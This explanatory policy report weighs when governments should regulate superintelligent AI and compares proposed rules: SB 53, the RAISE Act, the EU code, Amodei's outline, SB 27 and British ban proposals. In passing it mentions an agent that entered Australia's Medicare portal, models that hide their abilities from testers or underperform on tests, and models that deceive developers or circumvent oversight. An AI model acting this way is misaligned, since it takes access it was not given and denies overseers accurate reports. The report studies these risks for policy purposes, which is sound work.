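Brookings thought the danger was remote and concluded that governments could deal with other things first. Some politicians have accepted a similar forecast but concluded that governments should start preparing at once. Their argument depends more on how long governments take to prepare than on when superintelligence will arrive.

### Who holds the middle position?

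Rishi Sunak argued for acting early in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), six days before the Bletchley summit. He mentioned superintelligence and quoted the extinction statement, but called a complete loss of control an unlikely and extreme case. He said people did not need to "be losing sleep over" it and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still believed leaders had a responsibility to act, because the consequences would be so serious and the companies building the technology were issuing the warnings themselves.

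Sunak argued for early action, by which he mostly meant learning more about AI. He had put £100 million into a taskforce, and he now announced the institute that became AISI and proposed an international panel of experts. He refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

Sunak did not want companies to mark their own homework, and said so again in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But the institute he created has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how the leading developers train their models.

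Three months after the speech, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee went further in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). It judged that an existential catastrophe would almost certainly not happen within three years and was highly likely not to happen within ten. The three-year period ends in February 2027, and the forecast has held so far. The committee thought lesser catastrophes, with more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage, were unlikely within three years but could not rule them out.

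They wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, and thought it "naïve" to rely on companies' promises. But they opposed extensive legislation aimed only at language models, because the technology was too new and the risk of stifling it was too great. They considered fears of extinction exaggerated, and based their case for compulsory tests mainly on the lesser catastrophes.

The nearest recent equivalent is Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. In *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026), he doubted the "logical loops" that lead from misbehaving models to an existential threat and said he was much more focused on present risks. He still called testing "clearly insufficient" and wanted stronger defences. His view may have changed since. *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026) reports that by 2 December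 he was suggesting that he did worry about extinction.

Lee (2026) reports in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, thinks AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. This commits her to very little, since "eventually" sets no date. More ministers favour preparation than would pass a law against a danger they consider distant.

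### Slow laws and short warnings

The European Union's AI Act is a rough guide to how long a law can take. The European Commission announced its proposal in *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), and most of the later dates below come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | |
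| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Models on the market before August 2025 must comply | 2 August 2027 | 6 years 3 months |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |

The row for older models comes from PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Legislators brought in the duties on general-purpose models a year before most of the Act because the technology was moving so fast (Radel-Cormann, *Early application of the AI Act*, 2025). Even so, the Commission spent the first year holding "compliance dialogues" with developers it could not yet fine. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every seven months,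 as METR's older estimate has it, it would grow about 500-fold in five years and three months.

The EU probably took longer to regulate AI than most governments would. Its Act covers much of the economy in 27 countries, and legislators added the duties on general-purpose models during the negotiations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI took effect about a year after it was introduced, or nearly two years after the introduction of an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

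Changing a law can also be much quicker than making one. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the amendment took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This is only mildly encouraging, since businesses wanted the delay and would have fought stricter rules much harder.

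Slow legislation would matter less if governments could count on a long warning. Britain's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the warning signs of a pandemic are well understood, but that nobody had spelled out the equivalent for an AI catastrophe. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". Waiting is safe only if a warning would leave enough time to pass and enforce a law, and nobody knows how much time it would leave.

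It is hard to judge how soon the danger could arrive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the peers that language models could not make and carry out long-term plans, which a system would need in order to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that fixing this would take more than 20 years. About three years later, METR's results on long tasks showed progress on the ability Russell thought was missing.

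### The Collingridge dilemma

Another reason to start early is that technologies become harder to change over time. The British academic David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

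Rachel Coldicutt, who runs the consultancy Careful Industries, described much the same choice to the Lords. Moving quickly risks bad rules that discourage useful work, but waiting for harm may mean spending years on a complicated law that tries to undo business models companies already depend on. She cited Britain's Online Safety Act, which came long after social media, as a warning against waiting. AI companies are already harder to restrain than they were in 2023. Anthropic, for instance, now has public shareholders who would lose money if a government halted its research.

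Half of Collingridge's dilemma is an argument for waiting, so it can't by itself justify early rules. Collingridge himself advised relying less on forecasts and keeping technologies easy to change even after they have spread.

That advice is hardest to follow when a mistake is permanent. Google DeepMind told the committee that once a developer makes a model openly available, people can get round its safeguards and the spread of its abilities is "irreversible". Extinction is the extreme case, because no one would survive to learn from it.

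### A worked decision

These premises can go into a simple calculation. Acting now beats waiting if

D × q × r × H > C

- D is the added chance, if the government waits, that a dangerous system arrives before the rules do.
- q is the chance that this ends in catastrophe.
- r is the share of that risk the rules would remove.
- H is the loss in a catastrophe.
- C is the cost of acting early, including the cost of any bad rules.

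Delaying regulation can carry a substantial risk even when the danger is probably distant. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone builds a dangerous system, which puts the median arrival date about 34 years away, around 2060. Suppose also that a law takes five years to put in place. A government that starts now has its rules after five years, and one that waits five years has them after ten. The delay matters only if the system arrives between those dates, and the chance of that is 0.98⁵ − 0.98¹⁰, or about 9%.

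If D is rounded up to 0.10, q is 0.05 and r is 0.2, their product is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, so acting early is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.1% of the loss. For a catastrophe that destroyed the equivalent of a year's world output, that limit is about nine hours of output.

All these figures are invented, and changing them changes the answer a great deal:

| Case | D | q | r | Highest cost worth paying |
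|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1% of H |
| Danger much less likely in the gap | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01% of H |
| Rules that barely work | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005% of H |
| Rules that do nothing | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | Nothing |
| Rules that add to the risk | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Less than nothing |

If r is zero, early rules are a waste however likely or terrible the catastrophe. The case for a law in a single country is weakest on this point. On 6 December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). If he is right, r is close to zero for Britain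 acting alone, and could be negative if AISI lost the chance to examine dangerous models.

John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems, had given the Lords the opposite advice. He favoured more international coordination but warned that Britain would fall "far behind the curve" if it waited for consensus before acting at home. Both men could be right, because a British law might remove little risk by itself and still prepare the country to carry out a later international agreement.

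The EU has more influence because developers want its customers. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn from the European market, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can use these powers to enforce the duty to address loss of control, as *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. But the powers do not apply to a model that its developer never offers in the European market.

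There is also a technical limit on r. AISI's directors say there is no reliable method of control yet. Until somebody finds one, a rule that tells developers to make their models safe can't remove much risk. Most of the benefit would have to come from rules that let officials see what is happening and stop it.

### The case for waiting

Critics of early regulation are right that laws can fix on the wrong target, and rules can also become entrenched. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recalled the "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required someone carrying a red flag to walk in front of a vehicle. The history supports the critics more strongly than the committee's account suggested, because Parliament wrote the act for steam engines, 20 years before Karl Benz built his first car, and versions of it restricted British motorists until 1896.

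The peers' example of excessive caution about regulating was the seat belt, which was invented in 1885 but not compulsory for British drivers until 1983. Counting from 1885 overstates the delay, because the modern three-point belt dates from 1959. Even so, people died in the 24 years after that because no simple rule required drivers to wear one.

The AI Act's first draft did not provide for the general-purpose models that soon dominated the subject, and its current rules may also become outdated. The extra duties for the most advanced models start at 10²⁵ training operations, a threshold that will cover the wrong models if better algorithms achieve more with less computing. But because the legislation was already under way, legislators could add duties for general-purpose models without starting again. Witnesses also told the Lords that health and safety law had lasted remarkably well. Britain's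 main statute on the subject gives employers a general duty to protect people and leaves the details to regulations, which are easier to replace.

A more serious argument for waiting is that governments would know more later. McLean told the committee that nobody had tests for AI as good as even the first stage of a drug trial, and a government can hardly require a test that doesn't exist. Brookings expects ordinary work on today's misbehaving models to provide clues about future ones. AI might also eventually help solve the problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers which problems people could leave until they have a superintelligence that does what they want, and warns that some opportunities to act pass early. Controlling the superintelligence plainly can't wait until then, because the help would come from the system that people need to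 control.

The years since Sunak's speech are a fair test of how much governments learn by waiting to regulate. They have learned a lot about what models can do, largely because AISI and others tested the models, but much less about how to control them. Companies still hold most of the evidence. Waiting therefore works best for a government that can demand information from companies in the meantime, which usually takes a law.

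A huge H magnifies the expected harm of a mistaken rule as well as the expected benefit of a good one, which weakens the familiar objection that the formula can justify anything if H is large enough. If a rule had even a small chance of driving development to a less careful country, the same arithmetic would count just as strongly against it. The size of the loss is therefore not enough to justify a rule until someone has shown that the rule reduces the risk.

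One can also make the case for early regulation without an enormous H. In the worked example, waiting adds a 0.5% chance of catastrophe (D × q) over a five-year gap, or about one in 1,000 a year. If the catastrophe were extinction, each person's annual risk of death would rise by that amount. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats one in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an industry may normally impose on a member of the public. The added risk in the example is ten times that limit, even without counting future generations. A risk 100 times smaller would fall well below the limit, so this test would not support early regulation in every case.

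The last argument against regulating early is that resilience is better than prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would rather help society withstand bad uses of AI than keep the technology in a few hands. Hardened hospitals and power grids are useful whoever attacks them, so the expense is justified even if predictions about superintelligence are wrong. For harms that people can recover from, this is probably the better investment. It offers much less protection against a system that could defeat the defences or cause irreparable loss, which is what supporters of early regulation worry about. Resilience also needs some early law, since companies rarely report their own security breaches voluntarily.

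### If the danger is close

People who share Evan Hubinger's fear of extinction within a decade find the middle position far too relaxed. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti calls on governments to ban superintelligence now rather than wait for "another warning shot". Axios adds that the ways of averting disaster get harder to use as systems become more capable.

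The calculation partly supports them. If the yearly chance of a dangerous system is 30% instead of 2%, D rises only from about 9% to 14%. But the chance that the system arrives within five years, before either government has any rules, is then 83%. A law that began today and moved at the EU's pace would become enforceable in about March 2032, which is too late for someone who expects superintelligence in 2028.

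Governments can act much faster when they already have the legal power to do so. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its models, without having to wait for Congress. Such a power can take years to create, but officials can then use it within days, which is a reason to pass laws in quieter years even if nobody can predict the emergency.

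Sunak's advice to prepare has held up better than his advice not to lose sleep over the risk. A ban like Miotti's could remove more of the risk than a testing law, if the United States and China both kept to it. A ban in Britain alone would immediately face Reynolds's objection. If the danger turned out to be distant, a ban would also do far more harm than a testing law, because people would give up any good a superintelligence might have done them. The case for a ban therefore depends much more on getting the forecast right.

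## What rules have been proposed for systems that do not yet exist?

Anyone who drafts a law on superintelligence, whether a ban or a testing requirement, has to describe a system that nobody has seen. Britain's Parliament faced a similar problem in 2001, when it outlawed human reproductive cloning before anyone had cloned a person. It could do this because cloning involves a specific act, placing in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, and a doctor can recognise that act before doing it.

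A developer trains a dangerous AI model in much the same way as a harmless one, so drafters have no distinct act to regulate. They therefore pick a trigger, a measurable fact that brings a duty into force, and hope that it coincides with the danger. California's criteria for a good trigger, listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, include whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

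### Four triggers

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, meets those criteria best. A developer chooses it in advance, and it leaves traces in chip purchases and electricity bills. It also used to be a fair guide to a model's capability. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's is 10²⁵.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure includes the later stages of training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A company can therefore build a leading model while staying below California's threshold.

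A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If, to take an invented figure, they became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. By 2045, training it would take less than two minutes on a single H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but even a few years of it would make the threshold useless.

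Revenue is easy to check from company accounts, and a revenue trigger spares start-ups the paperwork, but revenue has little to do with danger. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. Better algorithms make revenue an even worse guide to danger, because they let a company with few customers train a powerful model.

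A capability trigger targets the danger directly, but developers mostly learn what a model can do after they have trained it, and a model may do worse on a test than it could. Fast progress also makes tests obsolete. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterward, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

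A rule triggered by an event, such as a serious incident, requires no forecast. It works if the first accident is small and somebody notices it. OpenAI did not discover until August that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal in June. When models improve quickly, a company may build a much stronger model before it finds out what the previous one did.

### Disclosure and reporting

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to National Law Review, its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. JD Supra's *California SB 53* notes that the plan must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". *SB 53* also provides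 for companies to send the state confidential summaries of those internal risks. These summaries can cover the period before a model's release, which President Trump's June 2026 order mostly does not cover.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers*. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate category covers some models that deceive their developers. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified.

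Legislators weakened the bill to meet objections. They raised the revenue threshold, which had been $100 million, dropped independent audits planned for 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered, according to a California Compute analysis (2025). The state's technology department can now only recommend new definitions, which the legislature would have to adopt by passing an amendment. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

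SB 53 makes most sense if there are several years to learn, though it contains no forecast. If superintelligence came in 2028, Californian officials might have a confidential warning but no power under the law to stop the company. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If superintelligence came in 2045, officials would have almost two decades of safety plans and incident reports to draw on, provided someone had kept the law's threshold up to date.

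A company can comply fully with SB 53 and still build something it cannot control. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the best reply, which is that the law is meant to produce evidence for later rules by making companies disclose what they know and letting officials check it. This is a good reply if superintelligence arrives in 2045, but a poor one if it arrives in 2028, which would leave little time to write those rules. California may act well before 2045. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards compulsory standards.

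New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and they removed that prohibition from it. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

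New York's law, like California's, is based on the assumption that there will be time to learn. In 2028 New York might hear about a dangerous model up to 12 days before California did, but neither state could order a shutdown. By 2045 the office would probably matter more than the reporting deadline, because its staff would have 18 years of practice. The differences between state laws look manageable so far, despite the usual complaint that companies will face a different set of rules in every state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

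The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties are compulsory. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model. They also define risk tiers based on capabilities and estimate when one of their models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far. They promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

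The code therefore doesn't need its own timeline, since each developer has to supply one. Its trigger is also easier to correct than California's. The 10²⁵ compute threshold creates only a presumption of risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as risky or change the number without a new law.

In 2028 the code could stop a developer from proceeding if the developer admitted that the risk was unacceptable. Its weakness is that the developer is the first to judge its own product, with billions at stake. The Commission can challenge that judgement, but its officials would have to know enough to contradict the people who built the model. They would have a better chance in 2045, after years of reading such assessments, though the code would need several rewrites by then.

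### Testing and waiting periods

Dario Amodei's November 2026 outline for American legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block risky training. A company that had a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", so he presumes that the danger is at most a few years away.

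If developers built five more such models before a superintelligence due in January 2028, five 90-day waits would delay it until spring 2029 at the latest. The real delay would be shorter, because staff and older models could continue the research. A developer might also avoid the waits by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counted as "much stronger". If superintelligence were due in 2045, a year's delay would hardly matter, and most of the benefit would come from evaluators who had spent two decades inside the companies.

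The length of the wait is the weakest part of the plan. Without a reliable method of control, there is no particular reason to think researchers will find and fix a hidden fault in 90 days. Pachocki's version, in which companies wait for a milestone instead of a date, handles this better. Amodei could answer that the wait is a minimum and that the power to block training covers the worst cases, but then the officials' judgement would matter more than the speed limit.

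The politics are also difficult. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm outside Anthropic, and Karpf had already asked in September whether the industry should police itself at all. But Congress would write the law and could make it stricter than Amodei wants. Parts of the plan are happening without a law. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry. According to a reply to backslashN, the company has also postponed a pretraining run until January 2027.

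A Californian senator, Josh Becker, introduced a bill on 8 December with a similar waiting period. Under SB 27, a developer could train, test and sell a new model during that period but not use it to automate frontier AI research. A second rule would cap the share of a company's computing power used for such research. Both rules would start on 1 April 2027, on the assumption that there is very little time to act. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Spending is a better trigger than revenue because it covers a rich laboratory with nothing to sell, but either would miss a developer that found a much cheaper method.

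The Obernolte–Trahan draft in Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, $100 million a year and have it license independent organisations to audit frontier developers. These auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate, whereas auditors under the Illinois law check only whether a company follows its own plan. The June text did not oblige companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Lori Trahan told Transformer that the version the sponsors introduced would.

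This design depends on having enough time to set up an auditing profession. If Congress passed it in mid-2027 and superintelligence arrived in 2028, the first auditors might have only just started work, while the three-year block on state laws about AI development would still prevent California from tightening its own. If superintelligence arrived in 2045, the block would have expired long before, and auditing could be as routine as it is in finance. Several AI safety groups opposed the draft, and the block was its most controversial part. Defenders of the draft say that the country urgently needs federal institutions and that waiting for a better bill would also take time. The argument for accepting the block is much stronger if the auditors' findings bind companies. Any version that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress.

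### Prohibition

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the British Parliament. The bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused. Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but backbench bills rarely become law without ministers' support.

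Sobel's bill does not depend on when superintelligence might arrive, although its supporters plainly think the matter urgent. If it came in 2028, the ban could stop a laboratory in London, such as Google DeepMind's, but not one in California or Beijing. That is the government's best argument against the bill. The letter's signatories anticipated this objection by asking Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing". His Manchester Compact does not propose a ban. If superintelligence were not possible until 2045, the law would forbid almost nothing for 19 years, except research that came very close to the legal limit. Parliament would then have to decide whether to keep the law.

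The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, has far more supporters. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. They want a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The organisers pointed out that companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. The statement has no legal force, though in September Axios listed a permanent ban among the proposals before Congress.

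If governments adopted those conditions, they would almost certainly keep the ban through 2028, given how far apart experts are now. By 2045 researchers might have met the conditions, so the rule is more flexible than a permanent ban. Critics can fairly object that a few determined dissenters might prevent a consensus forever. Supporters can answer that "broad" consensus does not mean unanimity, and that people who want to build something this dangerous should have to convince others first. The statement does not specify who would decide when a consensus existed.

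### Defining superintelligence and checking a ban

A ban also needs a definition that a court can apply. The organisers of the 2025 statement describe superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A prosecutor would need a list of tasks, a measure of human performance and a number for "essentially all". Suppose the law listed 1,000 tasks and banned any model that beat everyone at 950 or more. A model that beat everyone at 940 would be legal, even if those included hacking, persuasion and AI research. A developer could deliberately stay under the limit by leaving the model weak at tasks such as poetry and crosswords.

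Such a definition also fails California's first criterion, because nobody could apply it before training. A test could show that a system was superintelligent only after the developer had built it, and the system might be able to hide its abilities from the testers.

Drafters can avoid some of the difficulty of defining superintelligence by banning the steps that lead to it. The campaign group ControlAI, which published the letter to Burnham, tried this in an earlier proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would forbid AI that surpasses "human intelligence in general tasks" and would also forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. The second activity is easier to recognise, but a ban on it, taken literally, would outlaw much of what Anthropic and OpenAI do every day. ControlAI would leave the exact thresholds to an expert board that could revise them. This is probably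 the most workable answer to the problem of definition, since a regulator can change a number faster than Parliament can, but it also gives a small board enormous power over an industry.

If rules applied across borders, each government would have to check that the others were complying. Inspectors could look for chips, since they cannot see an algorithm. About 25,000 H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, take roughly four months to perform 10²⁶ operations and draw something like 35 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 2,500 of these chips for the same time, and many ordinary data centres could hold that many.

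For this reason, backslashN considered Kaplan's disclosure very bad news for international agreements. Plan A, a proposal for a monitored slowdown, would have made algorithmic progress public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit it. If dangerous models need less computing power than its authors thought, inspectors would have to watch more clusters, and a secret project could catch up sooner. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in such models, monitoring large clusters would still work for a while.

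Negotiators could set a limit low enough to leave a margin for more efficient training methods. A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. If methods became three times as efficient each year, that margin would last about four years. In 2028 most advanced chips will probably still be in large data centres belonging to a few companies and governments, so inspectors might be able to verify a ban that the United States and China both wanted. By 2045 the same amount of computing power could be cheap and widespread, and inspectors would then need access to far more places than any government now allows.

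### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Status in December 2026 | Timeline presumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | In force | None stated; needs years to gather evidence |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None stated; needs years to gather evidence |
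| EU code of practice | 10²⁵ operations or designation by the Commission, then capability tiers | Assess loss of control; go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Voluntary; the Act behind it is binding | Each developer's own forecast |
| Amodei's outline | A much stronger model | Testing, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal; Anthropic follows parts of it | A few years at most |
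| SB 27 (California) | $1 billion in research spending and a model above 10²⁵ operations | Cap on research computing; delay before new models do AI research | Introduced on 8 December | Very short; starts in April 2027 |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill (Congress) | Being a frontier developer | Regular audits by licensed organisations | Draft; must start again in January if not passed | Long enough to set up an auditing profession |
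| Artificial Superintelligence Bill (Britain) | Superintelligence itself | Do not develop, deploy or operate it | Introduced; the government opposes it | None stated, but urgent |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence itself | Do not develop it without scientific consensus and public support | No legal force | Within about a decade |
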